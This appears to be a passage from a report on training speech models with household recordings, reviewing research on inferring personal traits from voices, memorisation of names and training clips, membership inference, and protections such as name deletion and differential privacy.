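Recorded talk is already plentiful. The 7 million hours of audio used to train Moshi are about as much as the residents of 15,000 two-person homes say at home in a year. *J-CHAT* (2024) describes a collection of Japanese dialogue from YouTube and podcasts, which the researchers used to train a version of dGSLM. Such recordings are a good substitute for home recordings when a model is learning accents and pronunciation. They are less useful for learning what people talk about in private, because podcast guests know that strangers will listen and people rarely upload routine household conversations.

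Companies can also train models on their own users' chats with AI. Zhou and colleagues used a large public set of these chats, which contain worries that people might never mention to their families. But in a chat, people explain themselves to a machine that can't see the room and has no stake in the outcome. A model could learn from chats how a man asks for advice about his marriage, but not how he talks to his wife. Zhou and colleagues also tested a rival model trained only on the user's side of such chats. It predicted the test data less well than their own broader model, with a perplexity of 8.4 compared with 5.0. The true difference may be smaller, because the test data came from the same sources as their own training data, which favoured their model.

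The third reply is that home speech would correct some of the web's distortions but add others, because private talk also leaves things out. People hide purchases, illnesses and doubts from those they live with, and may be more honest on an anonymous forum than with a spouse. Much of what matters in a home also goes unsaid. Dan and Priya never mention his mother's birthday, so a model would have to infer it from a few vague words about a parcel.

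The remaining argument is narrower but still somewhat persuasive. Family talk includes ordinary events in proportions closer to those of real life, and it shows people misunderstanding each other and clearing it up. Web text, podcasts and chats all cover this poorly, and a model that advises people about their home lives would benefit from it.

A random sample is enough to get the proportions right, though. Suppose that 1% of family conversations are about money. A random sample of 100,000 conversations would estimate that share to within about 0.06 percentage points, 19 times out of 20. The margin would be wider in practice because conversations from the same home resemble each other. A few thousand households could provide a sample of that size. In the Hindi project, nearly 15,000 people recorded themselves for pay. Recruiting whole families would be harder, and those who agree may not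 be typical. Still, a company that recorded millions of homes for this purpose would collect far more speech than it needed.

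## What could a model reveal about the people recorded?

A model trained on recordings from thousands of households might learn that parents of toddlers often sound tired in the evening, a general pattern that reveals nothing about any particular parent. A model can reveal something about a particular person, such as Priya with her parcel, in two ways. The first is inference, in which someone gives the model a new recording of Priya and asks it to estimate her age, health or mood. The second is memorisation, in which the model has retained part of a recording of Priya from its training data.

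Deleting Priya's recordings from the training data would keep a model from memorising them, but not from inferring things about her. A model can estimate a person's age from their voice even if it never trained on recordings of them.

### Inference from voices and household sounds

Smart speakers already recognise enrolled residents by voice. To find out what else a voice gives away, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *The Man Behind the Sound*, gave four general-purpose audio models recordings from public collections and asked simple questions, such as how old the speaker was. Qwen2-Audio did best on most of them:

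| What the model had to identify | Recordings | Correct | By guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | Volunteers' speech | 98.1% | 49.9% |
| Emotion | 24 people performing 8 emotions | 90.5% | 11.3% |
| Age group | Volunteers' speech | 68.0% | 17.3% |
| Household activity | Sounds of 10 daily events | 62.3% | 4.5% |
| Health condition | Patients with six diseases | 48.8% | 10.9% |
| Accent | Volunteers' speech | 39.6% | 4.9% |

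The emotion score probably overstates how well a model could recognize emotion in a kitchen, because performers try to make an emotion obvious, while Priya said "It's fine" to hide one. The score for household activities includes partial credit for close answers.

The health score is a poor guide to how often a model would wrongly label a healthy person as ill. Suppose a model detects 90% of cases of a disease that affects 1% of people, and correctly clears 90% of those without it. Among 10,000 people, it would flag 90 who have the disease and 990 who don't. About 92% of its warnings would be wrong, but an insurer or advertiser might still use them.

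*HearSay Benchmark* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on 22,064 clips, mostly from public lectures, with labels from speakers' biographies and other records. The best model for each trait was right about age in 50% of cases, health in 50%, education in 58% and income in 61%. Most models came close to the best one on health but were far behind the best on the other three traits. Even a high score can be misleading. A model called MERaLION came second on income, with 52%, but its guesses about such social traits hardly changed when the researchers gave it empty audio. People who give public lectures are also an unusual sample, and they speak more clearly than someone shouting to a device from another room.

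Both studies used models from 2025 or earlier, so current ones may well be more accurate. Reasoning step by step already raised the best model's accuracy on income by about 11 percentage points.

Some models refuse to answer such questions. GPT-4o-Audio refused every question about weight and 94% of those about income, while most of the others rarely refused. When the researchers instructed six models not to infer personal traits, refusals on income rose from 28% to nearly 100%, but refusals on gender stayed below 1%. A refusal protects Priya only from other users, because the company that runs the model could remove the instruction and make the same inference.

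There is much less evidence on relationships. In the 2025 study, Gemini 1.5 Pro received a clip of people talking over clinking dishes. It answered that the person had close, like-minded friends and was "Middle Class or higher". The researchers had no labels to check this answer against, and anyone might make the same guess about a dinner party.

Working out a household's routine is easier and doesn't require a voice model. If someone asks Alexa to turn off the bedroom light around eleven every night and sets an alarm for 6:15, the times in the request history show when that person sleeps. A week without requests suggests that the home is empty.

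### What the companies have inferred

Outside researchers have audited what the makers of voice assistants infer from requests. In *Tracking, Profiling, and Ad Targeting in the Alexa Echo Smart Speaker Ecosystem*, Iqbal, Nikkhah Bahrami and colleagues (2023) set up nine Echo speakers, each with its own Amazon account and an invented interest, such as fashion or pets. They installed the 50 most-reviewed skills for that interest on each speaker and played the skills' sample commands in a synthetic voice. A tenth account with no skills served as a control. The researchers then visited the same websites from all ten accounts and recorded how much advertisers bid to show each one an ad.

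Installing the skills made no clear difference to the bids. After the spoken commands, six of the nine accounts attracted significantly higher bids than the control, and typical bids were about two to five times as high. The study's best-known figure, bids up to 30 times higher, comes from comparing the largest bids for the health and fitness account with the control's average, but that account's bids overall were not significantly higher.

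Iqbal and colleagues also asked Amazon for the data it held on the accounts. Amazon listed advertising interests for only three of them. "Fashion" made sense for the fashion account, but Amazon also listed "Pet Supplies" for the smart home account. After the researchers released a first version of the paper, Amazon updated its Alexa privacy pages to say that it uses Alexa interactions to target ads. They had found no such statement there before.

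*Echoes of Privacy* (Khezresmaeilzadeh, Dubois and colleagues, 2024) examined Google Assistant, Alexa and Siri over 20 months. The researchers created new accounts, played the assistants 24,530 recorded queries designed to suggest particular traits or interests, and checked which labels the companies assigned to each account.

Google had assigned labels before anyone asked a question. Of 200 unused accounts, it marked 195 as homeowners and 195 as not parents. After the queries, it correctly relabelled 80% of the accounts posing as renters and identified 70% of those posing as married people. It identified none of the accounts posing as parents. Typed searches gave Google more accurate labels than spoken ones, and did so in about two days instead of 18. Across the seven labels that at least one method produced, typed searches were right 63% of the time and spoken ones 34%. (The paper gives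 48% for speech, but this leaves out two labels that speech never produced.)

Amazon assigned no interests after general questions, but it assigned the correct interest every time after commands such as adding a product to a shopping list. The researchers found no profiling labels based on Siri requests in the data Apple returned.

These audits cover what people asked for, not how they sounded. Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues deliberately kept the voice as neutral as possible, and they could see only the labels the companies disclosed. These labels are ordinary account data, so a company can delete or correct them without retraining a model.

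### Names that speech models memorise

*Extracting Targeted Training Data from ASR Models, and How to Mitigate It* (2022), by Amid, Thakkar and colleagues at Google, first showed that a trained speech recognition model can reveal its training data. The researchers measured how often a model trained on about 1,000 hours of audiobooks supplied the missing name when transcribing a sentence in which it was inaudible.

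In *Noise Masking Attacks and Defenses for Pretrained Speech Models*, Jagielski, Thakkar and Wang (2024) looked for names in a model first trained on audio without transcripts. To get text out of it, they trained it further on transcribed speech, after removing sentences with titled names such as "Mister Soames".

| Result | Trained on audio and transcripts | First trained on audio alone |
|---|---|---|
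| Correct name, sentence from the training data | 11.8% | 1.6% |
| Correct name, unseen sentence | 0.9% | 0% |
| Any name, sentence from the training data | 55.2% | 10.8% |
| Any name, unseen sentence | 49.1% | 2.9% |

The rows for unseen sentences are essential for interpreting the others. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (2026) argues that researchers should always compare training data with similar data the model never processed, because a model can produce the right words simply by predicting well. The 11.8% passes this test, since the model supplied the correct name for only one of 111 unseen sentences. The 55.2% mostly reflects a general tendency to put some name after "mister", which the model did almost as often with unseen sentences. Such a guess can still expose somebody's name if the name is rare.

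Jagielski and colleagues found that a model can reveal words it received only as audio, never as text, although it rarely does. This matters because a company might assume it's impossible. When the researchers kept only the more promising answers, up to 8.5% were correct.

These rates would probably be lower for a model trained on home recordings. A novel repeats its characters' names many times in one narrator's voice, and the audiobook model trained on its data repeatedly, whereas Amazon's ILASR method trains on each new recording only once. But some households also repeat names, for instance by asking Alexa to call the same relative every evening. A model that returned even 1% of those names could hardly pass the European test for an anonymous model.

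The part of an assistant that interprets transcripts can also memorise its training data. *Canary Extraction in Natural Language Understanding Models* (2022) describes recovering a four-digit code that researchers had planted in such a model's training data. The best attempt had a 50% chance of success, but it required full access to the model.

Researchers disagree about how far this risk extends. *Extracting Training Dialogue Data from Large Language Model based Task Bots* (2026) argues that task assistants don't memorise users' words, because training teaches them to produce the response and not the request. *Unintended Memorization of Sensitive Information in Fine-Tuned Language Models* (2026) treats personal details as at risk even when they appear only in the input. The planted code supports the second view, at least for older models.

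### Newer speech models

Recent studies mostly examine the narrower question of whether someone can tell that a recording was in a model's training data. Finding this out doesn't reveal what the recording contains, because the tester usually needs a copy already. But it can reveal that a person used a particular service, and it could help a narrator prove that a company had trained a model on their voice.

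In *Membership Inference Attacks against Large Audio Language Models*, Dong, Lin and Lee (2026) tested whether two open models, whose training data is public, reveal which clips they were trained on. A test's score is how often it ranks a training clip above an unseen one, so guessing scores 50%. On one audiobook collection, the test scored 94%, but a simple program that never used the model scored almost 100%, because the training clips and the unseen clips differed in obvious ways, such as length. On the two collections without such differences, the test scored between 49% and 52%.

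A weak signal remained in a collection of political speeches, with scores of 62% and 68%. It disappeared when the researchers replaced the original voices with a synthetic one reading the same words. They conclude that the models remember a particular voice together with particular words. That is possible, but a program that never used the models scored 67% on the same collection. The synthetic voice removed differences in recording quality as well as the speakers' identities, and either change could explain why the signal disappeared.

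The risk is greater for models that a company adapts to particular voices. In *Hearing the Whispers*, Cai, Zhang and colleagues (2026) examined three speech synthesisers that had been further trained on small collections of recordings of British and other English speakers. On the same scale, their scores for telling whether a person was in the training data were above 80% in every setting and close to 100% in some. Scores for individual recordings were between 80% and 90%. No company is known to have adapted a synthesiser to recordings from smart speakers, but a product that imitated a family member's voice would carry this risk.

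Some speakers can also be at greater risk than the average suggests. In *Evaluating the Vulnerability of End-to-End Automatic Speech Recognition Models*, Shah, Szurley and colleagues (2021) tried to identify the recordings used to train speech recognition models. When they trained a model in a way that discourages memorisation, their test was right only 52% of the time overall. But for about a quarter of speakers, it identified training recordings with a precision above 75%.

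### How well do the protections work?

Companies can protect the people recorded in several ways before or during training:

| Protection | What it hides | What it leaves | Cost in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removing account names | Whose account a recording came from | The voice and everything said | None, since a speech model doesn't need account names |
| Altering voices | The speaker's natural voice | The words, and often the rhythm and background sounds | Probably highest for accents and children's speech |
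| Deleting spoken names | The names that a filter finds | Other names, addresses and events | 0.1 to 0.4 more errors per 100 words in the two name studies |
| Differential privacy | Most of the effect of any one record | Patterns shared by many records | Often substantial for large models |

Removing account names does nothing about memorisation, because a speech recognition model trains on the sound and the transcript, and both stay the same.

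Altering voices is more promising, and Dong and colleagues recommend it based on their synthetic-voice test. But they altered the clips they used to question the models, not the clips the models had trained on, so they didn't measure how well the method protects speakers or how much less useful it makes recordings for training. The loss could be large for a company that wants home recordings because they contain unfamiliar accents and small children. If a synthetic adult voice reads a four-year-old's request, the model learns nothing about how four-year-olds sound. A milder change, such as the shift in pitch that Meta makes before human review, keeps more of this information but also more of what could identify the speaker.

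Deleting names worked well in the audiobook tests. When Amid and colleagues silenced the names after titles such as "mister" and removed them from the transcripts, the model never supplied a correct name. Its errors rose only from 2.0 to 2.1 per 100 words on clear speech. In the audio-only model, the same method cut the rate of correct names to between 0% and 0.3%, while errors rose from 4.0 to 4.4. A company has to remove the name from the audio as well as the transcript, because a model can memorise it from the recording.

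Family members seldom use titles such as "mister" with each other, so a filter for names in home speech would have to recognise first names, nicknames and street names in noisy recordings. An assistant also needs to understand names when someone asks it to make a call. Errors on names barely change the overall error rate, because names are a small share of all words.

Amid and colleagues also tried silencing one random word per sentence and adding background noise during training, which requires no filter. When they tested the model with silence in place of the name, this cut the share of names it got right from 11.8% to 0.3%. The share fell only from 7.9% to 5.9% when other kinds of noise replaced the name, so testing with silence alone would have greatly overstated the protection.

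Differential privacy offers a mathematical guarantee instead of a test result. Suppose a company trains a model twice, with and without one recording. In the simplest version of the guarantee, the probability of any outcome can differ between the two runs by at most a factor of e<sup>ε</sup>. The company chooses ε (epsilon), and a smaller value means stronger protection. To provide the guarantee, training software usually limits how much each recording can change the model's weights (clipping), then adds random noise.

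The protection depends on what counts as one record. If ε is 0.01 for a single recording, the factor is about 1.01, which is excellent protection. But a home that makes 100 recordings a month contributes 1,200 a year, and for all of them together ε can be as high as 12, a factor of about 160,000, which guarantees the household almost nothing. The company could treat everything from one home as a single record, but it would then have to add more noise, which makes the model less accurate, or use recordings from many more homes to keep the same accuracy.

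Amid and colleagues left differential privacy out of their comparison because it makes large models less accurate and requires more computing. *Unintended Memorization of Sensitive Information in Fine-Tuned Language Models* found that it sometimes reduced leaks more than other methods, but was unstable and tended to make text models less useful. Clipping alone, without the noise that differential privacy adds, may be a good compromise, although it doesn't guarantee privacy. *Efficiently Train ASR Models that Memorize Less and Perform Better* (2024) reports that one form of clipping reduced both memorisation and error rates in speech recognition models.

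Keeping recordings on the device doesn't remove the need for such methods. *A Method to Reveal Speaker Identity in Distributed ASR Training* (Dang, Thakkar and colleagues, 2022) showed that a speaker can be identified from the change their recording makes to a model's weights. Combining the changes from many devices, as federated learning does, should make each speaker harder to identify.

None of these protections prevents a model from inferring information about a speaker from a new recording. A model trained with perfect differential privacy could still learn how age affects voices in general, and then estimate Priya's age from a new recording of her voice.

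### Recognising a family without its voices

Suppose a company replaces every voice in a conversation with a synthetic one and deletes all the names, but the speakers still mention their twins, a greyhound and a parent's night shifts at the hospital. If 1 in 100 households has twins, 1 in 100 has a greyhound and 1 in 50 includes someone who works nights at a hospital, and these facts are unrelated, then about 1 in 500,000 households fits all three. In a city of 100,000 households, probably no other family would match, and a neighbour who read the transcript would recognise them at once.

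Identifying one speaker in a conversation can also help identify the others. Once the neighbour has identified the parent who works nights, the other adult is probably that person's partner, and the neighbour can connect anything the partner says about a diagnosis or a debt to a named person. The same applies to a friend who came to dinner and had no say in the recording.

The company could give each speaker a different synthetic voice in every recording, so that nobody could link a family's conversations to each other. But a model would then lose the connections that distinguish months of family talk from a set of short clips, such as how a disagreement on Monday affects a favour on Thursday. Deleting mentions of the twins, the greyhound and the night shifts would protect the family even better, and would also remove much of the everyday detail that web text lacks.
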